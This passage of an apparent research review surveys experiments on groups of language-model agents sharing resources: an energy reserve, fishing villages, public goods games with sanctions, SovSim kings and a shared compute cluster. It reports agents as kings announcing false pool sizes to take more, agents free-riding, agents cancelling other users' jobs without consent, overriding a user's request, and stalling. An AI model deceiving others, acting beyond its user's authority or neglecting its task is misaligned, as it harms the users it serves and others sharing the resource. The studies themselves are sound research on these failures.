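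Both benchmarks need a discount factor. A loss 14 rounds away counts for 49 per cent of a loss now at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 23 per cent at 0.90. The planner left no reserve gap in any of the four main conditions at either value. Open access left none at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, but under scarcity its gap depended on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Fast renewal, ratio 1.2 |
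|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| 0.94 and 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

As with the grim trigger, restraint benefits an agent only if it gives enough weight to the future, but here no agent threatens to punish another. A patient agent draws less from the reserve because it will need the electricity later, even though three others will share whatever it saves.

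Under the scoring rule, switching off 0.46 kWh lowers an agent's score by 0.23 a round. Once the reserve is empty, an agent is short 2.75 kWh a round. Switching off that much lowers its score by 1.375, about six times as much, and buying it from the grid lowers its score by 2.75.

The planner's result is strong evidence that the groups could have sustained the reserve. The open-access result is less certain because its agents must choose fixed fractions to contribute, switch off and draw for the entire run. They can't draw freely at first and cut back once the reserve is empty, as Grok's agents seem to have done. Cutting back later reduces the harm agents suffer from draining the reserve, so self-interested agents with that option might drain it even at a discount factor of 0.95.

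### Are the models impatient?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like impatient optimisers. In the two scarce conditions, GPT's gaps fall between the open-access gaps for discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's close to those for 0.90. The researchers are describing the path of the reserve and don't claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models. They say limited planning, a partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same path.

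These caveats matter more than the label. Drawing whatever is still needed gives the same gaps as open access at 0.90, so Grok's results would look much the same for any lower discount factor, including zero. The label fits the fast-renewal check less well, because open access at 0.90 has a gap of only 0.193 there, while the three models had gaps of 0.630 to 0.717. If the models had the fixed discount factors that the other conditions suggest, they should have done far better in this check.

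Direct tests of patience have produced different results, although mostly for other models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small Qwen models a standard questionnaire that asks them to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. But their preferences were unstable, and step-by-step reasoning made one model more impatient and another more patient.

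The same study offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some versions, a deadline of one to five years ruled out the larger sum. GPT-5.4 Mini, which is also in the energy study, was among the few models that almost always chose the reward that could arrive in time. This result is evidence against a general inability to reason about time, although the test measures whether a model can take a deadline into account, not how patient it is. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices between sooner and later rewards followed no standard pattern of discounting, so there may be no stable discount factor to find.

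Miscalculation is a plausible alternative, and the instructions may have contributed to it. They say that the renewable source brings "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is correct only above half capacity. Below that, a lower reserve renews more slowly, so an agent that believed the instructions would wrongly expect a drained reserve to refill quickly. Gemini's results improved with more reasoning, which also points to miscalculation because its goal and information had not changed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) likewise found that, in a plain commons game, groups survived longer when their models were better at the reasoning the game required. But miscalculation can't fully explain the results for GPT and Grok, which gained nothing from extra reasoning.

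The mistake is harder to notice because the agents have no history. Each decision is a new request to the model, and the request contains only the current state. An agent that sees 22 kWh in the reserve can't tell whether the level has been rising or falling, and it doesn't know what it drew the night before. GovSim's agents, by contrast, learn every member's harvest after each month, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept this feature in its own runs.

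An attentive agent could still have spotted the problem in a single round. At a ratio of 1.2, it sees an expected renewal of 9.17 kWh at the start, and it knows from its instructions that the other three agents have the same role. If it assumes that they also need 2.75 kWh each, the total need is 11 kWh, which is more than the expected renewal.

The wording of the goal also matters. The instructions tell each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasts, and they warn that heavy drawing lowers future capacity for everyone. But they also tell it to keep its own battery charged and to limit both grid electricity and curtailment, even though curtailment is the most direct way to spare the reserve. An agent that took these instructions literally would draw from the reserve first and curtail only when it had to.

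*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) shows how much such wording can affect models' behavior. Models played a collective-risk game, in which players contribute towards a shared target and may lose their remaining money if the group misses it. When the chance of loss was zero, contributing was pointless, yet most models contributed anyway. After the researchers stated the goal explicitly, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing, while Grok 4.20 barely changed. Even with a stated goal, most models did not adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. These results come from a public goods game, so they can't be used to predict what models would do with an energy reserve, but they suggest that testing one set of instructions provides only weak evidence for a claim about impatience.

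On balance, the evidence suggests that the agents are more likely to be meeting each night's need without forecasting the reserve than forecasting it and not caring. Two simple experiments would help distinguish these explanations: showing the agents the last few reserve levels, and correcting the sentence about renewal. An agent that didn't care about the reserve's future would keep draining it in both experiments.

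The result is also limited because GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, cheap models and the main runs used low reasoning effort. The most capable models of 2026 may do better, particularly if extra reasoning helps them as it helped Gemini. The study also had no mixed groups, so it doesn't show how a careful model would fare among careless ones.

### More sophisticated agents and a fixed capacity

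Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, also varied scarcity, but with a resource that can't be depleted. In each round, seven agents decide whether to request access to a resource with C places, such as charging points for electric cars. C is fixed within each run and ranges from 1 to 6 across runs. If no more than C agents request access, those that did score +1 and those that held back score −1. If more than C do, the scores are reversed. An agent therefore does best by requesting access when few others do and holding back when many do.

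The agents run on old and tiny language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Johnson argues that phones, cars and medical devices without a reliable connection might run models of this kind. The models don't reason about the game. Each receives a string of digits showing how many agents requested access in recent rounds, and predicts the next digit. A separate program, which knows C, adds up the probabilities for the digits 0 to C. The total, x, is the model's forecast that there will be room. The agent then requests access with probability

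px + (1 − p)(1 − x)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p at 1 follows the forecast and one with p at 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Identical agents request access at random with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents.
2. Identical agents adjust their dispositions according to their scores.
3. Different models all follow their own forecasts.
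4. Different models also adjust their dispositions.
5. Different models adjust their dispositions and form groups with agents like themselves.

The first two levels have exact mathematical solutions. For each of the other three, Johnson ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds at every capacity. With fewer than four places, the random agents at level 1 overloaded the resource least and the learning agents at level 2 overloaded it most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best and nearly eliminated overload. The curves crossed where the number of places was about half the number of agents, and they crossed at about the same ratio in further runs with 11 and 15 agents.

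Johnson attributes the crossover to group size. At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus a loner. A group of three that moves together overloads a resource with two places but fits into one with four. Splitting up also limits the swings in demand. If all seven moved together, the variance of demand could reach 7² = 49, whereas two groups of three and a loner keep it to about 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. This is why forming groups reduced overload under scarcity, although it made overload slightly worse under abundance.

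Part of the crossover follows from the design. The dispositions at levels 4 and 5 start out evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If all seven models made the same forecast, their probabilities of requesting access would add up to 3.5, regardless of the forecast or the capacity. Agents that together make about 3.5 requests a round will usually exceed a capacity of two and rarely exceed a capacity of six. Learning changes the dispositions later, but Johnson found that average demand at level 5 stayed at 3 to 4 even when capacity was higher.

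The random agents must know the capacity to set their probability at C/N. They aim to fill the resource exactly, so they overload it fairly often even when it is large: 32 per cent of the time with two places and 36 per cent with five. The sophisticated agents do better under abundance partly because they leave places empty. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report underuse as a failure in its own right in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

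Agents can also score points without getting access, because those that stay away win whenever the resource is overloaded. With a single place, level 5 agents overloaded the resource 91.5 per cent of the time, yet those that followed their forecasts won in 84.2 per cent of rounds. Most of these wins came from correctly predicting an overload and staying away.

Johnson cites an earlier study of larger models as evidence that the problem isn't confined to tiny ones. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) told groups of three or four agents the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two places, a group of large models that included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent, and random requests would have done so in 31.25 per cent.

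This is weak support for the crossover. Two places for four agents is a ratio of one-half, where Johnson's levels should do about equally well. Mori and Johnson also concede that the runs differed in more than model size, including the personalities that the prompts assigned. When three large models competed for one place, they overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds if their prompts made them cautious and in 89 per cent if their prompts made them optimistic.

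Their more general point about similar agents is sound. If N agents each request access with probability q, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of c, the variance of total demand is

Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)c]

With seven agents and two places, a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the variance in demand. Average demand stays the same, but large crowds become more common.

Overload in these two studies is congestion. A crowded round harms the agents, but the next round has the same number of places. As with a server, unused capacity can't be saved for later. The energy reserve, however, can be depleted, because overuse reduces what it can produce the next day. Unused electricity remains available, up to the reserve's capacity.

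Similarity between agents therefore has different effects in the two cases. Four copies of one model can preserve a half-full energy reserve by behaving identically, as long as each draws about 2.29 kWh when renewal is 9.17 kWh. Seven identical agents that want two charging points need some way to behave differently, such as a random draw or taking turns, because if they all make the same choice, either all seven turn up or none do.

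## Rules, penalties and unequal power in groups of language models

The agents in GovSim and the energy reserve all had the same rights, and none could fine an overuser. Other researchers have let agents vote on rules and punish one another, let them choose whether to be subject to penalties, and given one agent more power than the rest.

### A village that votes on its fishing rules

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues put ten language-model agents in a fishing village without telling them how effort turns into fish or how quickly the fish breed. They worried that a model given an explicit payoff formula might recall a cooperative strategy from its training text instead of working one out. (The agents still knew they were villagers sharing a lake, so they could have recognised the textbook story.)

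Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches αeR fish, where R is the stock and α is the efficiency of fishing. It eats a fixed amount and saves the rest.
2. Every agent may name one villager to punish, which reduces that villager's savings.
3. Every agent rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a rule for the village.
4. The agents vote on the proposals, and the program copies the winning text word for word into the next round's instructions.

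An agent whose savings fall below zero starves. A run ends at the first death, when the lake is nearly empty, or after 50 rounds. A village can therefore fail by fishing too little, which was impossible in GovSim, as well as by fishing too much. Overuse harms every villager, and the damage lasts for the rest of the run. The agents see one another's effort and total payoff, but nobody tells them the sustainable yield.

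The fish follow the same logistic rule as the energy reserve, with a capacity K of 300. Gupta and colleagues compared a scarce lake, where the growth rate r is 0.2, with a rich one, where r is 0.6. The maximum sustainable yield, rK/4, is 15 fish a round in the scarce lake and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per villager.

The experiment also varied the agents' starting strategies. Altruistic agents began with a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents with one such as "Take as much as you can before others do". Some villages mixed the two. Each of seven models ran ten times in each combination.

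In the scarce lake, villages of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Villages of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting strategy. The only statistically significant difference between models was between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

The models differed more clearly at the rich lake. DeepSeek-R1's villages often lasted all 50 rounds, especially when they started out selfish, and they survived significantly longer than any other model's. Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT-4o's villages lasted about 30 rounds whether they started out selfish or altruistic. Among the smaller models, selfish villages did better than altruistic ones, which sometimes starved even though the lake could have fed them. Restraint stops helping once the stock is safe, and these agents had no formula for finding that point.

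The rules the villages adopted show some of the difference. In Gupta and colleagues' examples from the rich lake, the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o villages both began by voting for full effort, mistakenly believing that this would sustain the stock. By round 10, the DeepSeek-R1 village had cut its target to 0.6, while the GPT-4o village had cut its target only to "0.9 or lower". The GPT-4o village reached 0.6 by round 30, but again as a ceiling, which gives a hungry villager no reason to fish more. The DeepSeek-R1 village later moved to a range of 0.6 to 0.65 and added support for poorer villagers.

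The prompt format may explain part of DeepSeek-R1's lead. The prompts call for a single number with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, so it can still do the arithmetic first, whereas GPT-4o has to produce the number straight away.

Agreement among the villagers did not guarantee survival. Gupta and colleagues measured how similar the agents' personal strategies were at the end of each run and how closely they matched the group's average. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on both measures, but it was one of the smaller models whose villages collapsed early under scarcity. Vinitsky's learning agents had the same weakness because they reinforced whatever norm the group happened to settle on.

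### Choosing whether to live under penalties

The villagers in Gupta's study could always punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets agents choose in every round between a group that allows penalties and rewards and one that doesn't.

Seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. After choosing a group, each agent contributes c of its 20 tokens to that group's pot and receives

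20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions)/n

where n is the number of agents in the group. If all seven join the same group, each token returns only 0.23 to the agent that contributed it, so an agent always earns more by keeping its tokens. Everyone has another 20 tokens per round, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another. One token spent on a reward gives another member 1 token, and one spent on a punishment takes away 3.

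A free rider harms the other members of its own group. The agents know the payoff formula and see everyone's past contributions and sanctions. But the program reshuffles their identity numbers every round, so no agent can build a reputation. The agents can't talk. The pot resets each round, so there is no sustainable amount to calculate and no lasting damage.

Each agent ends a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes, and can end with 52 if everybody contributes everything. An average contribution of c should give an average payoff of 40 + 0.6c. Rewards don't change this average, because they only move tokens between members. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the difference between the last two columns of the table is roughly the number of tokens lost to punishment.

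| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riding | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 46.6 | 41.5 |
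| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 43.2 | 39.8 |

(Free-riding is the share of decisions in which an agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.)

The first four models are conventional and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns over time. All the conventional models became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative. Contributions by o1-mini fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about half its tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting.

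The paper's subtitle, which says that reasoning models "become free-riders", is too broad for these results. Two of the three o3-mini settings produced little or no free-riding, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each. Only o1-mini showed widespread free-riding in repeated runs.

A group can also lose more through enforcement than it gains from cooperation. The o3-mini agents at the high-effort setting contributed more than those at the other two settings, yet they ended with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The GPT-4o agents earned the most and used almost no punishment. Every model used more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one used 1.66 punishments for every reward.

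The cooperative models would probably have contributed without the threat of a penalty. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the harm of a punishment from 3 tokens to 1, Llama-3.3-70B still contributed 94 per cent of its tokens, though this was a single run. The agents also chose their groups, so contributions in the sanctioning group may have been high only because cooperative agents preferred to join it.

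The models explained their decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. In the cooperative groups, 92 per cent of explanations for contributions appealed to cooperation, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini. About 28 per cent of o1-mini's explanations openly referred to free-riding. In one, an agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. o1-mini's agents treated their own earnings as the objective, although the prompts set no explicit goal.

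These simulations date from early 2025, and later reasoning models have behaved differently in other games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 with generous and extortionate partners. Their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones, so they were not following a fixed rule of free-riding. DeepSeek-R1's success in the fishing village is further evidence that reasoning does not in itself make models selfish. But neither experiment let models choose between groups with and without sanctions, so we don't know from them whether a newer model would repeat o1-mini's choice.

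Much of this result does not carry over to a depletable resource, where doing nothing counts as restraint. A penalty in this game can improve the next round because the pot resets each round, whereas a penalty for overfishing a lake may come after the fish are gone.

In this game, each group has its own pot, so an agent that leaves the sanctioning group loses its share of what that group produces, whereas a fisher who rejects a village's rules can keep fishing in the same lake. Letting users opt out of penalties is therefore more dangerous in a commons, unless those who opt out also lose access. The risk that punishment will use up the gains from cooperation applies in both settings, and Hughes's envious agents had already encountered it in the orchard.

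### One agent with more power than the rest

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* removes the option to punish and changes who holds power. Its simulation, SovSim, adapts a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars for 12 rounds. Each can take up to 30 dollars a round, in multiples of 3, and whatever remains doubles, to a maximum of 120 dollars. The pool collapses if less than 12 dollars remains.

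SovSim has four versions:

- Equals: all four agents choose at the same time.
- Boss: one agent moves last, after seeing what each of the others took, but has the same limit of 30 dollars.
- King: one agent moves last and may take everything that remains.
- King with control of information: the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose. The others can't see the true figure, and their instructions warn them that the announcement may be false.

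Overuse harms all four agents, and the damage carries over into later rounds. The agents know how the pool grows, but nobody tells them that half of it is the sustainable yield. Only a boss or king sees what the others have taken before choosing. No agent can penalise another or change the rules.

An agent that takes z dollars from the pool receives z/3 + L/4, where L is the amount left after everyone has chosen. Taking 3 dollars earns an agent 1 but lowers every agent's payoff by 0.75, so the taker gains 0.25 overall while the other three lose 2.25 between them. This incentive to take exists in every round, including the last. The group would do best to take nothing, which would give each agent 30 a round, compared with 20 from a sustainable harvest of 15 dollars each.

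The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs for each model and version:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
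| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 95 | 65 | 27 | 13 |

Groups of equals achieved near-perfect results, but they seem to have rushed to take more at the end. The agents know how many rounds remain. Groups of Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash agents each earned a total of 920 and exceeded an equal share of the sustainable yield in 8.3 per cent of decisions. Four agents would get exactly these figures by taking 15 dollars each for 11 rounds and 30 each in the twelfth, which empties the pool. In theory, agents who know which round is last should abandon restraint from the first round, but these agents seem to have abandoned it only in the last.

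GPT-4o's kings behaved in much the same way. They took about 15 dollars a round through round 11, then about 75 in round 12, and explained in their written reasoning that there were no future rounds left to protect. If 84 dollars remain in the last round, a king that takes all of it gains 7 dollars and costs each of the other three agents 21. The kings' earlier restraint came from concern about later rounds rather than from a norm, since it disappeared in the final round.

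A boss has no larger allowance than anyone else, yet the average survival rate fell from 95 to 65 per cent. Even when the pool survived, the boss usually took more than an equal share. GPT-5's bosses took the full 30 dollars in almost every round, while their workers took about 9 each. The total of 57 dollars was just within the limit, so the pool refilled, but only because the workers took less. In such a round the boss would earn 25.75 dollars and each worker 18.75. With GPT-4o-mini, the workers often overused the pool too, and the pool lasted 4.4 rounds on average.

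The king's unlimited access did more damage. Across the six models in the main comparison, the pool lasted 4.5 rounds with a king and 8.2 with a boss. Mistral-Large-3's and Gemma-3-27B's kings took everything in the first round. Some subordinates also gave up on restraint. GPT-5's peasants took more than an equal share in 64 per cent of decisions under a king, compared with 8 per cent for its workers under a boss. The peasants often described cooperation as futile when the king could take whatever they left.

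The study compares the boss's 30-dollar limit to one of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The comparison is loose, because a sanction penalizes overuse without preventing it, while this limit prevents any single agent from taking more. The result is better evidence for limits on access than for sanctions, since such limits work even on an agent that doesn't care about the group or fear a fine.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the collapses. In a separate test of 50 questions, GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount, but as king it took 96 per cent of what remained and ended every run after one round. The titles weren't responsible either, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models the study checked. Calling the king "Agent D" made no meaningful difference to either model.

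In the main six-model comparison, kings with control of information announced a false figure in 94 per cent of rounds. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king. Compared with an honest setting, this made payoffs less equal and raised the king's share of what remained by about 9 percentage points. The pool lasted 0.7 rounds less on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most of these pools collapsed quickly under a king even without lying, so lying could not shorten their survival much. Gemini-3.1-Flash, which was not part of that comparison, survived all 12 rounds in the honest setting but only three when the king controlled information.

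Human kings in the original laboratory experiment took about 18 dollars on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took about 17 and GPT-4o-mini's about 73. The people played only once, but the models had 11 more rounds to play, which gave them more reason to hold back. A model that matches the human figure is therefore showing less restraint than it seems to.

### Separating visibility, penalties and consent

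In the successful groups Ostrom studied, members could usually see one another's use, penalise overuse and help set the rules. The experiments with language models can partly separate the effects of these three conditions.

SovSim's boss game comes closest to isolating the effect of seeing what others take, because the boss gets no larger allowance and no power to punish. Groups did worse with a boss. Seeing others' use helps a group when those who see overuse can respond to it, but it also lets whoever moves last see how much is left to take. The game also changes the order of play, so the result can't be attributed to visibility alone.

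Gupta and colleagues provide another test. They reran the fishing village with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, removing either the agents' chance to learn from their peers' results, the vote on a shared rule, or both:

| What the villagers had | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 rounds |
| Peers' results only | 17.6 rounds |
| A vote only | 27.1 rounds |
| Both | about 23 rounds |

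(The last figure follows from the reported average of 20.98 rounds across all four versions.)

Villages that voted without learning from their peers lasted longer than villages that did both. They lasted longest, 38.2 rounds, when they started out selfish. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copy whoever is doing well in the short term. This is plausible, because the villager with the most savings early on is likely to be the one that fished the most, so a public record of payoffs can make overfishing look successful. But the evidence is survival times, with no record of who copied whom. The pattern also differed between models. With voting alone, GPT-4o's villages lasted only 16.7 rounds, against 32.3 for the other two models, and Gupta and colleagues think GPT-4o benefits from combining voting with peer learning.

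Punishment remained available in all four versions, so this comparison doesn't show what it contributed. Gupta and colleagues tested removing it only with simple rule-following agents. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the stock declined faster and cooperation collapsed. Enforcement looks easier in this test than it is, because the agents punished only villagers whose catch exceeded the group's limit and, under the published settings, lost nothing by doing so.

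Language models don't reliably punish the right players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares a four-player public goods game with and without a punishment stage, which isolates the effect of the penalty better than letting agents choose their group. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and models sometimes punished players that had contributed a lot. The models that did this most often were already doing it in round 1, before anyone had been punished, so it can't have been retaliation. The paper reports this pattern as a secondary observation that needs replication.

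Such mistakes matter because a fine is effective only if (p − e)F > g, the condition given earlier. If restrained agents are as likely to be fined as overusers, p equals e, and no fine is large enough to deter anyone. Raising F would only increase the harm to those who held back. The same would be true of misdirected fines at a lake, although this experiment did not involve a lake.

Consent is the hardest of the three to isolate. Gupta's villages lasted 27.1 rounds with a vote alone, compared with 16.2 with neither a vote nor peers' results. But a vote also gives every agent the same written rule, and that alone could help them coordinate. Letting one village vote on its rule and then imposing the same wording on another could separate the two effects, but none of these experiments did this. Letting agents choose their group in *Corrupted by Reasoning* doesn't isolate the effect of consent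 either, because the agents that accept penalties may be the ones that would have cooperated without them.

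## Agents with different users sharing a compute budget

The fishermen and villagers in the earlier experiments acted only for themselves, but an agent at work usually acts for a user who has given it a task and expects results. When several users' agents share a resource, an agent that holds back gives up something on its user's behalf, perhaps without asking the user.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem using agents that share credit for calls to an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever doing so helps its own task. The credit runs out well before it resets, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used the service sparingly.

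### A night on a shared cluster

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated a research cluster on which each user's agent manages a queue of overnight jobs. The jobs produce output tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model generates, and they all draw on one token budget that is too small for them. The 25 scenarios have 4, 8 or 16 users. In one with four users, the budget is 100 million output tokens and the jobs need 288 million:

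| User | Jobs | Planned workers | Tokens needed | What the user wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 launch tests | 40 | 72 million | Executives need the results on Monday, and every gap raises a question |
| Viktor | 10 runs for a paper | 30 | 54 million | Give them priority, though the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 40 | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 1 build in two stages | 50 | 90 million | Friday is fine |

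The jobs start automatically in the early evening and have to finish by 9 a.m. Each worker (a process that generates text for a job) uses about 2,000 tokens a minute, so the 160 planned workers use about 320,000. At that rate the budget lasts about 312 minutes, but each job needs 900 minutes with its planned workers. If nobody intervened, the tokens would run out when Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's 90 jobs were each about a third done, and none would finish.

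In the fishery, an agent that did nothing took no fish, but here it leaves its user's jobs running, so restraint means pausing or cancelling them. One plan that fits the budget is to run all of Nadia's jobs and Viktor's first five, which use 99 million tokens in total, and cancel the rest.

An agent can also save part of its own user's work by finishing it before the shared budget runs out. Suppose Omar's agent pauses 20 of his checks and gives the other 20 four workers each, while the other agents change nothing. If a job speeds up in proportion to its workers, the 20 checks finish after 225 minutes, just before the budget runs out at 250. Omar gets 20 routine results instead of none. But those checks use 36 million tokens, and the other 64 million would not have been enough for all of Nadia's launch tests.

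Overspending harms all the users, including the one whose agent caused it, because only completed work counts. The agents know the budget, and a dashboard shows them every job's owner, workers and spending. They can't fine one another, but any agent can cancel any job, and a log records who did it. The budget doesn't renew during the night, so the damage lasts until the run ends in the morning. Leftover tokens are worth nothing, so an agent can also hold back too much.

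### The effect of extra workers

The cluster is also limited to 400,000 tokens a minute, which is enough for 200 workers at full speed. A job can have up to 100 workers, so three jobs of that size would need 600,000. The scheduler, the program that shares out capacity, then cuts every job in proportion, and each worker gets about 1,333 tokens a minute instead of 2,000. The cuts interrupt text while it is being generated. The cluster discards the partial output, generates it again and counts the repeated work against the shared budget.

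A smaller excess is harder to notice. Suppose 100 jobs have two workers each, which exactly fills the limit, and one agent adds ten workers to its job. Demand rises to 420,000 tokens a minute, and each worker's share falls to about 1,905. The enlarged job gets about 22,900 tokens a minute instead of 4,000. Each of the other 99 jobs loses about 190, just under 5 per cent of its speed.

So far the agent has only moved capacity from other jobs to its own, since the 99 small losses add up to its gain, but the repeated work makes the whole group worse off. The amount of waste isn't specified in the cluster's rules, but if it were 5 per cent of all output, the group would lose 1.2 million tokens an hour, two-thirds of what one of Nadia's tests needs. All the users share that loss, while the agent that caused it gets most of the benefit.

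### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara and colleagues compared teams, in which each user has a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that handles every user's jobs. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best achievable value. The agents don't see these values and have to infer priorities from what users write. For two Claude models, the average scores were:

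| Who managed the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Team without messages | 7% | 2% |

The researchers also tested GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and Qwen3.8-max. Across the models, the coordinator's lead was clearest with 8 and 16 users.

Rivalry between users can't account for the whole shortfall. Sonnet 5 teams that could exchange messages fell 88 points short of the best plan, and a single Sonnet 5 coordinator serving every user still fell 68 points short. For Opus 5, the shortfalls were 70 and 36 points. Most of Sonnet 5's shortfall and about half of Opus 5's therefore remained without rivalry. The coordinator also read all the requests together, so the rest of the shortfall reflects both conflicting interests and poor communication.

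### Overuse, stalling and interference

Many agents in the larger teams never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent (about 2.6 agents per team) to 10 per cent (about 1.6). The share for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82 to 25 per cent. In 96 per cent of runs with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent tried to act in the last third of the night.

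Paliskara and colleagues linked the lower scores of larger teams to this inactivity, to late starts and especially to tokens used on jobs that never finished. Those unfinished jobs were a form of overuse, because the team kept more work running than the budget could cover. But the agents probably overused the budget mainly through neglect. The jobs would exhaust it unless somebody stopped them, so few agents had to take anything extra. An agent that stops its own jobs benefits the whole group, so the cluster has some features of a public goods game.

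GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run depending on the model. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. (Another Sonnet 5 model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.) Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Stopping a low-value job saves tokens for a better one, whoever stops it, much as the time-out beam preserved apples in the orchard. Users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk would still have reason to object.

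Some failures in the study's other environments have little to do with overuse. In one environment, personal assistants place a group food order or book a trip, and one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Between 65 and 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, included at least one edit that overrode the request. Timing was an important part of the problem. In runs that ended with an order or booking, the request was sent to the agent responsible at least 94 per cent of the time, but that agent received it before committing only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

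The researchers reran failed Claude team runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request survived in 73 per cent of reruns with the check and 46 per cent without it. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Greater generosity would not have helped an agent that had not yet read the request.

### Leaders and stated priorities

Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own, to the Claude teams on the cluster. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

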